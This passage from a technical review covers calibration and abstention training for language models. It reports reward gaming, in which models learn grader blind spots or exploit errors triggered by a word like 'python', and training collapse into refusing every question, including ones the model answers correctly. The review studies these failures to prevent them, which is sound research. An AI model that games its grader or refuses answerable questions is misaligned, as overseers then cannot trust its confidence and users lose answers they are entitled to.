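So far the error rates have been the same for every question. When they are, and a + b is below 1, the best reports keep the ranking of the true probabilities. The informative model's reports of 0.81 and 0.28 still have an AUROC of 0.81 on the true labels, although it would be only 0.77 if measured on the noisy labels. A simple rescaling can then recover the true probabilities.

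Real graders' error rates are rarely this uniform across problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a model grader, working without reference answers, that rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If it accepted no wrong answers, the model being trained would earn the most reward by reporting 0.46 confidence in an answer to a hard problem when that answer had a 0.9 chance of being right, and 0.50 in an answer to an easy problem when the chance was 0.5. It would be rewarded for reporting less confidence in the answer more likely to be right, and no single rescaling formula could correct the order.

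Uneven grader errors can also make a model's confidence seem to discriminate between right and wrong answers when it doesn't. Suppose a model answers 50 numerical questions and 50 questions in words, and is right 80% of the time on both. The grader's only mistake is to reject 40% of the right answers in words. The model then earns the most reward by reporting 0.80 confidence on the numerical questions and 0.48 on the others. On the grader's labels, these reports have perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.67. On the true labels, the AUROC is 0.50 and the ECE is 0.16. The model has learned which questions the grader handles badly, and a developer could easily mistake that for knowledge of its own errors.

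GRPO adds a further difficulty when the grader makes the same mistake on every response in a group. Suppose it rejects eight right answers to one question. With a correctness-only reward, all eight would get zero, so the question would not affect training. With RLCR, each response gets minus the square of its stated confidence, so the least confident response gets the highest reward. Training then lowers the model's confidence on a question it answers correctly every time. Such groups may be common, since Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same question. Shared difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

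The worst grader errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that a grader's average error rate at the start of training doesn't predict how much harm its errors will do. When a particular word triggered the errors, the harm depended on how often the model already used that word and how strongly its use correlated with correct answers. In one of these experiments, Gupta and Joshi report, the grader accepted wrong answers containing "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Under RLCR, such an answer with a stated confidence of 1 would earn the maximum reward and be scored as perfectly calibrated. A model could similarly exploit a grader that accepts answers hedging between candidates.

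### The nearest experiment

No published experiment appears to have flipped correctness labels under RLCR or a similar reward and measured the effect on a language model's stated confidence. In the closest study, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026), Khan and Misri trained Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a question with fixed options, then returns a probability for each option. It writes no text, but its training resembles training with a calibration reward. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), Laya's trainer adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and rewards the resulting probabilities using a strictly proper scoring rule.

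Khan and Misri replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones and tested each model on 1,065 questions whose labels they left unchanged. In most runs, they chose the wrong label at random. In one run, they used the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one.

| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
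| None (average of four runs) | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, with the confusable option | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

At 10% label noise, accuracy and ECE barely changed, even though the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident. ECE doesn't show this shift because it measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, not their direction. Checks for label noise should therefore also include mean confidence minus accuracy.

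The formula predicts a drop of about this size. With k options, replacing labels at random lowers confidence in any option whose true probability is above 1/k, which includes nearly every answer a model would choose. Multiplying the clean models' mean confidence by the share of labels left intact gives about 85%, 75% and 57% for the three random settings. The measured values are about 3 to 4 points lower.

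Confusable labels lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random ones at the same rate. Real labeling errors may be more like the confusable ones. When Khan and Misri had a second language model label the test questions, its labels differed from the originals on 3.5% of them. Laya was wrong on 39.9% of the disputed questions and 12.2% of the others, so the doubtful labels were concentrated where Laya was weak.

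The experiment has only one run for each noise setting, and language models wrote all the data. After training, Laya's trainer rescales the probabilities using a tenth of the training rows, and those rows contained wrong labels too. The underconfidence could therefore come from the training, the rescaling or both. Khan and Misri don't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether noise made the probabilities less informative.

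### Auditing a sample by hand

Before training, people should grade a random sample of the model's own answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits a model that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. The labelling form in that audit showed people the model's verdict, and the sample was too small to rule out that this had swayed them.

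Auditing only the rejected answers is not enough to measure a, the share of right answers that the grader rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were right. If the grader had rejected half of all answers and accepted no wrong ones, a would be 28%.

Estimating a and b separately is also important, because the two kinds of error partly cancel in an overall accuracy. In the catalogue audit, the grader made 8 false acceptances and 16 false rejections, which together changed the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

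The sample needs right answers to estimate a and wrong answers to estimate b. When both error rates are small, Lee and colleagues show that the most precise estimate of accuracy comes from a ratio of wrong to right answers of about

$$\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{b}{a}},$$

where s is the share of answers that the grader accepts. They suggest a pilot of about ten answers of each kind to get rough values of a and b. For the invented error rates and the 100-question example, an audit of 200 answers should contain about 146 right ones and 54 wrong ones. That would give a to within about 5 percentage points. The estimate of b would be rougher, since only about one of the 54 wrong answers would have been accepted.

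Developers should repeat the estimate for each level of difficulty and each type of answer. They shouldn't define difficulty by how often the grader accepts the model's answers, because a question would then count as hard if the grader rejected right answers to it. Difficulty ratings from people or a more reliable grader would avoid this.

Small groups make the correction unreliable. The catalogue audit estimated one of the error rates from only three films outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections also become unstable when 1−a−b is small. In either case, grading more answers by hand is safer than trusting the correction.

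### Repairing the labels or correcting the reward

Repairing labels is better than adjusting for their errors, because repair recovers information that no formula can. Some repairs take little effort or compute. In one checker configuration that Gupta and Joshi describe, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. Another method has a small model regrade only the rejected answers, which raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. Regrading can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it lowers a but may raise b, and the study didn't report how many wrong answers the second grader accepted. When the reference answers themselves were wrong, the only remedy Gupta and Joshi found to work was checking them again.

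If errors remain and their rates are known, a developer can invert the formula after training. A stated confidence c becomes

$$\frac{c-b}{1-a-b},$$

which turns 0.81 back into 0.9 and 0.28 back into 0.3. If the rates vary between kinds of question, each kind needs its own correction.

The reward itself can also be corrected. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to adjust any strictly proper score so that its average under noisy labels equals its average under true ones. RLCR's reward is easy to adjust, because for a label of 0 or 1 it simplifies to

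$$R = 2cz - c^2.$$

Their method then amounts to replacing z with

$$z' = \frac{z-b}{1-a-b}.$$

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.02, z′ is 1.114 for an accepted answer and −0.023 for a rejected one. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the reward is 1.19 for an accepted answer and −0.85 for a rejected one, compared with 0.99 and −0.81 without the correction. The grader accepts 90% of correct answers, so the average reward for a correct answer is 0.99, the same as with a perfect grader.

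The correction makes individual rewards noisier. The gap between the two values of z′ is 1.14 in this example and would be 2.0 for the model grader on MATH-500. The exact guarantee applies only to the average reward. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would disturb that guarantee, though Damani and colleagues trained without that step. Liu and Chen tested their scores on human judgments and forecasts, so their method still needs to be tested in language model training.

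These corrections all assume that, within each group of questions, label errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that a similar correction to a correctness-only reward failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong references matched the model's own mistakes. The corrections also don't protect against label errors that the model learns to trigger.

### Calibrating and testing with clean labels

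Developers who rescale confidence after training need good labels for that step too. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) tested this on medical image classifiers with 20% of the labels wrong. For one classifier of chest X-rays, ordinary temperature scaling on the noisy labels raised calibration error from 4.6% to 11.8%. Penso's method groups predictions by confidence, uses a formula for the label noise to estimate the true accuracy in each group, and fits the temperature to those estimates. This reduced the error to 1.5%, about the same as temperature scaling on clean labels. The method needs only the average accuracy in each group, so it doesn't have to identify which labels are wrong.

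*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calibration method that needs neither clean labels nor known error rates. It gives less weight to labels that the classifier's predicted probabilities contradict. On tabular data with noisy labels, average ECE fell from 0.188 to 0.113, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.900 to 0.891. The method worked less well when the noise mostly turned positive labels into negative ones, as happens when a grader rejects correct answers. At 40% noise, ECE was higher than with no calibration.

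Using this on a language model that states 0.95 confidence for nearly everything would be risky. Some of the labels that contradict the model mark its confident errors, which matter most for measuring calibration.

The final test should use human-graded answers that were not used in training or rescaling. If grading a large test set this way is too expensive, Lee and colleagues' correction can at least estimate overall accuracy from the grader's verdicts and a smaller audit. The correction still works if accuracy changes during training, provided a and b stay the same, but they may not. Gupta and Joshi cite a model grader that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, so developers should repeat the audit on the trained model's answers.

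Noisy labels can also distort the threshold a system uses to withhold answers. In *IntroConformal* (2026), a system filters the claims that a vision-language model makes about images, using labelled examples to keep the error rate below 10%. With clean labels, it abstained 25% of the time and had an error rate of 5.4%. After the experimenters flipped 15% of the labels at random, the threshold became stricter. The error rate fell below 0.1%, but abstention rose to 77%.

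## Getting a model to use more than a few confidence values

Even with perfect labels, a calibration reward can leave a model stating nearly the same confidence for every answer. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model already sometimes produces, so a model that almost never writes 0.4 gets almost no chance to learn when 0.4 is the best value.

Wang and colleagues measured the confidence of three open models before calibration training. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large collection of mathematics problems. For all three models, most responses had one of a few high confidence values, whether the answer was right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

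### Why rare values stay rare

When a model writes its confidence, it gives each possible value a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of stating value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it, and $J$ the model's current average reward over all values. The gradient, which tells the trainer how far to move the logit $\eta_i$, is

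$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

The bracket measures how much better a confidence value is than the values the model usually states. The gradient multiplies this by how often the model states the value, so even a much better value gets only a small update if the model rarely states it.

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 0.9 with probability 98% and 0.5 with probability 2%. The average squared error is 0.41 for 0.9 and 0.25 for 0.5, so 0.5 is clearly the better choice. The push towards it depends heavily on the starting point:

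| Probability of stating 0.5 | Average squared error | Push towards 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.410 | 0.0002 |
| 2% | 0.407 | 0.0031 |
| 20% | 0.378 | 0.0256 |
| 50% | 0.330 | 0.0400 |

If training followed this gradient in small steps, moving half the probability to 0.5 would take about nine times as many steps starting from 2% as starting from 20%. Starting from 0.1% would take about 155 times as many as starting from 20%.

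The samples have the same problem. With eight responses to a question, 85% of groups would contain only 0.9, so they would include no lower number that could earn more. Training can still make 0.9 less likely after a wrong answer, but the change is small because each sample changes its own value's logit in proportion to one minus that value's probability, a difference of only 0.02 for 0.9.

This argument is about speed. The push never reaches zero, and the best confidence to state is still 0.5. The argument also gives every answer its own logits, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all questions, so what it learns on one question can carry over to others. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues point out that reasoning models' outputs tend to become less varied during reinforcement learning, so rare values may get rarer before they are ever rewarded.

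### A partial failure

The training curves fit the argument. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, DCPO (Ma and colleagues' method, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately) and CoCA (in which the model states its confidence before its answer). ECE fell from 24–26% to 8–14% during training, but AUROC also fell, from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680.

The RLCR model also lowered its confidence too little on harder problems. Its accuracy fell by 39.1 percentage points, from 90.8% on the mathematics test set MATH-500 to 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7 points, to about 75%.

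But the same paper's test results look much better for RLCR. Averaged over eight mathematics test sets, RLCR's AUROC was 0.824, versus 0.719 for the untrained model and 0.732 for a model trained for correctness alone. On eight sets of general reasoning questions, it was 0.694, versus 0.657 before training. So RLCR did make confidence more informative, even though AUROC did not rise during training.

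The most likely explanation is that the two results cover different questions. The trainer discarded every question on which all eight responses were right or all eight were wrong. If the training curves come from the remaining questions, they barely reflect how well a model's confidence separates easy questions from hopeless ones. The test sets include both kinds, so confidence that follows difficulty raises AUROC there.

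Results on 2,000 held-out questions from the same collection support this. Without any filtering, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.166, compared with about 0.204 if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence. So its confidence was informative on the kind of problem it had trained on.

The improvement was also uneven. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.94 on the 2026 problems of AIME, a school mathematics competition, but only from 0.608 to 0.616 on MinervaMath. The comparison between MATH-500 and MinervaMath therefore includes one of the test sets on which RLCR is weakest.

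A model can also separate correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well with very few confidence values. The informative model in the 100-question example uses only two and has an AUROC of 0.81. The RLCR model's three most common values accounted for 68% of its responses on the mathematics tests, but its confidence could still rank answers usefully if it gives higher values to the answers that are more likely to be correct.

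### A narrow start that training overcame

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They trained Llama-3-8B on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR. Before this training, the model was badly overconfident, giving confidence above 0.7 on 88.6% of its errors. Afterward, that share fell to 3.9%, and average confidence on errors fell from 0.84 to 0.31.

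Confidence in right answers also fell, from about 0.93 to between 0.39 and 0.70 depending on the test set. The average is about 0.56 when the five sets are weighted by their number of right answers. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers therefore grew from 0.09 to roughly 0.26, whereas lowering every value by the same amount would have left it unchanged.

Some of that gap comes from differences between the test sets. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, right answers had an average confidence of 0.39. That is lower than the 0.43 for wrong answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. But within every set, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones, by 0.16 to 0.36.

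Another test used 500 questions and compared the model's confidence with how often it answered each question correctly:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 22 | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 97 | 7% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 137 | 14% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 182 | 38% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 5 | 80% |
| 0.9 and above | 57 | 78% |

The trained model used only seven different confidence values, and a Qwen2.5-7B model trained the same way used eight. Seven values were enough here because they covered most of the scale.

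One reason the narrow start did less harm may be that low values were not quite as rare. The untrained Llama gave 7.6% of its errors a confidence of 0.5 or less, so about 47% of groups of eight wrong answers would contain at least one low value. The incentive to change was also larger, because the model's average confidence was 0.87 and its accuracy only 35%. For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, moving from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the average squared error by 0.64, four times the gain in the worked example. A supervised warm-up may also have helped, since Guo and colleagues describe one for a companion experiment.

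### CalibSFT: widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues propose to fix the starting distribution with a round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Their method, CalibSFT, has five steps:

1. The untrained model answers each of 36,915 mathematics questions 50 times, and an automatic checker marks every answer.
2. Each response gets a new confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own label. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30. The reasoning and the answer stay as they were.
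3. The trainer selects 349 responses for each of 100 confidence values. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model always or never solves many of the questions.
4. The model learns the new confidence on all the selected responses, but learns the reasoning and answer only from the right ones.
5. Reinforcement learning then starts from this model, with its usual reward.

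Step 4 gives the confidence as a whole the same weight as the rest of the response. When every word had equal weight instead, the long reasoning far outweighed the few characters of confidence, and AUROC after fine-tuning was 0.62, compared with 0.77 in an otherwise identical run that used step 4's weighting. Training on the confidence alone cut accuracy on mathematics from 59% to 44%.

Fine-tuning alone isn't enough. It raised average AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.80, but lowered it on general reasoning from 0.66 to 0.61. It also made the model's confidence far too low on easy questions. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that the model solves 95% of the time, ECE rose from 3% to 31%, probably because the balanced examples contain as many low targets as high ones. RLCR training afterwards brought ECE back to 3%.

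With reinforcement learning added, CalibSFT improved the averages for all five methods tested. The other two were ReDoubt, which trains confidence only after training for correctness has finished, and C3RL, which uses a single digit from 0 to 9:

| Method | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, general reasoning | ECE, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
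| ReDoubt | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| CoCA | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| DCPO | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| C3RL | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.48 → 0.17 |

Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on general reasoning. Three repeated runs of RLCR and DCPO gave similar results.

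The gains matter most to a user who needs a low error rate. On mathematics, Wang and colleagues chose confidence thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted answers to at most 10%, with 95% statistical confidence. RLCR then let the models answer 31% of questions without CalibSFT and 63% with it. A perfect ranking would have allowed 82%. On general reasoning, where the models were right less than half the time, none of the five methods let them answer any questions at a 20% error limit without CalibSFT. With it, they could answer 17% to 23%.

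ECE did not always improve when discrimination did. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, DCPO had an ECE of only 2% but an AUROC of 0.59, because its confidence clustered around its accuracy of 83%. After CalibSFT, AUROC rose to 0.76, but ECE rose to 14% and the Brier score worsened from 0.13 to 0.17. For DROP alone, a developer would still want to rescale the new model's confidence.

### Does the wider range cause the gain?

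CalibSFT spreads confidence across the scale, and it also shows the model thousands of its own right and wrong answers with suitable confidence attached. Those examples could improve discrimination even if the range of values didn't matter.

Wang and colleagues also trained RLCR with coarser ways of expressing confidence, which helps to separate the two. These are the average AUROCs on mathematics:

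| Allowed confidence values | RLCR | RLCR after CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.736 | 0.796 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 0.790 | 0.841 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.05 | 0.818 | 0.861 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.01 | 0.818 | 0.863 |

CalibSFT raised AUROC by 0.06 even when the model had only three words for expressing confidence, so most of its benefit doesn't depend on having many values. The model has to assign the few it has to the right answers. Going from three values to 21 helped a good deal, but going from 21 to 101 made almost no difference.

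The evidence for the balancing step is weaker. Without it, the fine-tuned model had a slightly better AUROC (0.817 compared with 0.799), although 76% of its responses stated a value at one end of the scale. Balancing might still help by giving reinforcement learning a wider range of confidence values to work with, but the comparison stopped before reinforcement learning and so didn't test this.

CalibSFT also takes much more compute to collect responses than to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning took 8.8 GPU-hours, while collecting the 50 responses per question took another 147. By comparison, 200 steps of RLCR took 127. A developer can reuse the responses for other training methods, or collect only ten per question, which takes about 32 GPU-hours.

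### What it costs to sample the number

*CalibSFT* still has the model write its confidence as text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues that this is part of the problem, because the model picks the number by random sampling.

Varying the confidence for the same answer increases a model's expected squared error. Suppose the best confidence is 0.7, and the model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. Its average is right, but its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. In general, the extra error equals the variance of the number. A calibration reward therefore pushes the model to settle on one value for each response, but the model needs to try different values during training. Settling is harmful because, in practice, different responses tend to share a few values.

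The other drawback of shared values is that they create ties. If 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers have a confidence of 0.9, 48% of right-wrong pairs are tied. AUROC then can't exceed 0.76, however well the remaining values sort the answers. Ties also limit a user's choice of threshold.

Wang and colleagues give an example of this in a system that sends a small model's less confident answers to a stronger model. They first allowed the system to lose at most 1% accuracy compared with always using the stronger model, then relaxed the limit to 2%. Under both limits, the system sent 82.9% of questions to the stronger model with DCPO and 98.7% with CoCA. Presumably so many answers shared one confidence value that lowering the threshold enough to send fewer questions would have exceeded the 2% limit. After CalibSFT, relaxing the limit reduced the share sent from 77% to 33% for DCPO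 and from 72% to 51% for CoCA.

Responses with the same stated confidence can still differ in the model's output probabilities. One response might give the digit 9 a probability of 95%, while another gives it 60% and spreads the rest over lower digits. Both usually appear as 0.9 in the text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* recovered the difference by averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, with no further training. For untrained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the finer values improved the ranking of answers, raising AUROC from 0.64 to 0.77, but did little to reduce overconfidence, with ECE still at 0.44.

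### CREDO: reading confidence from two tokens

CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, computes confidence from token probabilities instead of sampling a number. It adds two reserved tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model first writes its answer and an analysis of what might be wrong with it. At the point where one of the two tokens belongs, the confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both.

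This number varies continuously with the model's weights, so the trainer can calculate how to change the weights to bring it closer to a target, without waiting for the model to produce a better value. The target is again a mix of the answer's own label and the success rate on the question. Ordinary reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the written analysis.

For a confidence c and a target t, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the difference between the two tokens' logits is

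$$2(c-t)\,c(1-c).$$

In the earlier example, with a confidence of 0.9 and a true probability of 0.5, this gives an average push of 0.072, about 23 times the push when the model samples 0.9 with probability 98%. But the factor c(1−c) shrinks near 0 and 1, so CREDO would also be slow to correct a model that started almost certain of everything.

CREDO also gives more weight in training to answers whose outcome differs most from the stated confidence, such as confident errors and unexpected successes. The idea is that the model can learn more from them.

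The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on 9,500 mathematics problems, with three runs per method. These are the averages over seven test sets:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC from digit probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | not applicable |

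CREDO was best on every measure. If a user kept only the most confident half of its answers, 98.6% of them would be right, compared with 95.8% for DCPO and 95.2% for RLCR. It also had 372 usable thresholds, while the other trained models had 15 to 22.

In the last column, where confidence is read from the digit probabilities, the model trained for correctness alone ranked its answers about as well as the models trained with the calibration rewards RLCR or DCPO. In this experiment, much of the apparent gain in discrimination from those rewards came from how the model wrote down its confidence, and little came from a better ability to detect its errors.

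The results on programming were closer. CREDO's AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.815 for RLCR and 0.776 for DCPO, but DCPO's rose to 0.849 when confidence was read from its digit probabilities. CREDO's advantage over DCPO was in calibration, with an ECE of 0.064 compared with 0.152. RLCR's ECE was about the same as CREDO's, at 0.075. When tested on mathematics, the programming models had an ECE of 0.117 with CREDO and 0.170 with RLCR.

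Several variants show which parts of CREDO matter. These results come from one run each on mathematics:

| Variant | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| Without extra weight on surprising outcomes | 72.1% | 0.122 | 0.904 |
| Without the written analysis | 70.9% | 0.096 | 0.902 |
| Reserved tokens trained by reward alone | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| Digit probabilities in place of reserved tokens | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.671 |
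| Correctness-only model with a separate classifier | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |

A continuous confidence score isn't enough by itself. Digit probabilities are also continuous, but training them directly gave a worse AUROC than RLCR. When the reserved tokens weren't trained directly, they ranked answers fairly well but were badly calibrated.

The most useful comparison for a developer is the last row, where a separate classifier that predicts correctness, attached to a model with no calibration reward, did almost as well as CREDO without its extra weighting. So it seems a developer could get most of the improvement in confidence over RLCR by training directly on the labels, without involving confidence in reinforcement learning. The classifier did worse on programming, where its ECE was 0.125, compared with 0.052 for full CREDO.

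### Choosing between the remedies

No published experiment appears to compare CalibSFT with CREDO directly. Both sets of experiments used Qwen3-8B and the same source of mathematics problems, but their results for plain RLCR differ too much to compare the remedies across papers. On MATH-500, CalibSFT raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.90, while CREDO reached 0.93, compared with 0.84 for RLCR in the CREDO experiments. On the 2024 AIME problems, CalibSFT left RLCR's AUROC at about 0.93, while CREDO reached 0.96, compared with 0.86 for RLCR.

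The choice depends partly on who will use the confidence. CalibSFT puts the number in the text, so users can get it through any chat window or programming interface. With CREDO, whoever runs the model has to read the confidence from the token probabilities and pass it on. A company serving its own model can do this easily, but a customer who receives only text has no access to the probabilities.

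The case for CREDO is stronger when that access is available. With CREDO, a model can learn a good confidence value without sampling it first, and its results on mathematics were better than any obtained with sampled values in the same experiments. CalibSFT is easier to add to existing training because it leaves the reward and the reinforcement learning method unchanged.

Developers can combine the two ideas. When Wang and colleagues read confidence from digit probabilities after training with CalibSFT and RLCR, average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.863 to 0.877. Reading the probabilities takes no training, so a developer can try it on an existing model before doing any.

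## Training abstention without losing answers the model knows

A model that states informative confidence leaves users to decide which answers to trust. Many developers would rather have the model say "I don't know" when it is unsure. The usual training reward for this gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. The best strategy under this reward is to answer only when the chance of being right is high enough to make the expected reward positive. But a language model trained on it can end up abstaining on every question, including those it almost always gets right.

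### When answering pays

If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - L(1-p) = (1+L)p - L.$$

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L and abstaining scores 0, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct, p, is above L/(1+L). This threshold is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. It is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.82 for L = 4.5 and 0.9 for L = 9.

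Suppose L is 4.5, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on each of the easy questions, which make up 40% of the total, and a 20% chance on each of the hard ones, which make up the rest. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4.

| Policy | Average reward | Questions answered | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.86 | 100% | 52% |
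| Refuse everything | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.18 | 40% | 4% |

Going from answering every question to refusing every question raises the average reward by 1.86 out of a possible 2.04, or 91%. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise from −1.86 to about 0 and level off, much as it would in a successful run. The remaining 9% is the reward for giving the user the correct answers the model knows.

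Refusing every question scores higher than answering every question whenever the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold. Here the accuracy is 48% and the threshold is 82%. On hard factual questions, accuracy can fall below the threshold even with a mild penalty. When AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark that uses L = 1, launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

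### How refusal spreads from hard questions to easy ones

In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how training can get stuck with the model refusing every question. In their analysis, the model first chooses whether to answer or refuse. It answers with probability a, and v is the log-odds of a. Training adjusts v to increase the average reward.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the distance. They expect it to stop the model from drifting into extreme behaviour. With a penalty of weight β, original log-odds v₀ and an average score m for answering, the push on v is

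$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[m - \beta(v-v_0)\bigr].$$

The factor a(1−a) multiplies the contributions of both the reward and the penalty, so both shrink to zero as refusal becomes nearly certain and a approaches zero.

Here is what happens in the example if the model doesn't yet distinguish easy questions from hard ones. It starts by answering 90% of the time, and β is 0.01, a typical value:

| Probability of answering | Average reward | Push towards refusing | Pull back from the KL penalty |
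|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.67 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.93 | 0.465 | 0.0055 |
| 0.1 | −0.19 | 0.167 | 0.0040 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.018 | 0.0007 |
| 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

In this table, the penalty's pull back is never more than 5% of the push toward refusal. The two would balance only when the probability of answering fell to around 10⁻⁸⁰. Making the penalty somewhat larger wouldn't help much, because the penalty for total refusal is finite. In this example, β would have to be above 0.73 before total refusal scored worse than the original model, and Che and colleagues put typical values between 0.001 and 0.05. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some of the time, because it grows without limit as refusal becomes certain, but standard training doesn't use it.

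A model can learn to refuse easy questions because it uses the same weights to decide whether to answer each question. Early in training, hard questions produce large losses, and the quickest way to reduce them is to make refusal more likely on all questions, including easy ones. By the time the model could learn to treat easy and hard questions differently, it answers so rarely that it gets almost no signal about which answers are worth giving. Vanishing gradients alone wouldn't cause this. If each question had its own log-odds of answering, the gradient on an easy question would always favour answering, and the model would end up following Chow's rule almost exactly.

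Che and colleagues prove that under these conditions the average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. In their model the collapse is temporary, because the decision layer keeps learning, very slowly, to separate the questions and eventually starts answering the easy ones again. Recovery is slow because the signal that separates the questions has a limited range, so the layer must give it a large weight, and the time needed grows exponentially with that weight.

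A simulation of this used L = 4.5 and equal numbers of questions at 90% and 20% accuracy. In the version where the model had the best information about which questions were easy, the ideal policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions. The trained policy answered none by the end of the simulation.

### How group normalization changes the threshold

GRPO can distort the rule in another way. When answers are rare, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty.

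If seven responses in a group of eight abstain and the other answers correctly, the correct answer's reward is 1 and the group's average is 0.125. The standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33, or 2.65. If the answer is wrong, its reward is −4.5 and the average is −0.56, but the standard deviation is also 4.5 times larger, so the advantage is −2.65. Because the two advantages are equal in size, training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 1/2, instead of above the intended threshold of 0.82.

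When the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 4.5, a model should refuse a question it has a 70% chance of getting right, since answering loses 0.65 on average. But once the model rarely answers such a question, GRPO pushes it to answer more often. When answers are common, the penalty takes effect again and GRPO pushes the model to refuse. The probability of answering therefore settles around one over the group size, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues checked this calculation with a small decision layer trained on top of a frozen language model. Once answers were rare enough, the push toward answering was about the same for every value of L they tried, from 1 to 9.

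Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem. In the group of eight, the advantages would be 0.875 for a right answer and −3.94 for a wrong one, which keeps the ratio of 4.5. But this change doesn't prevent the collapse into refusal, and neither does the common practice of discarding groups in which every response earned the same reward and sampling new ones. With that practice, the collapse takes fewer training steps but the same number of sampled responses.

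### Refusing questions the model can answer

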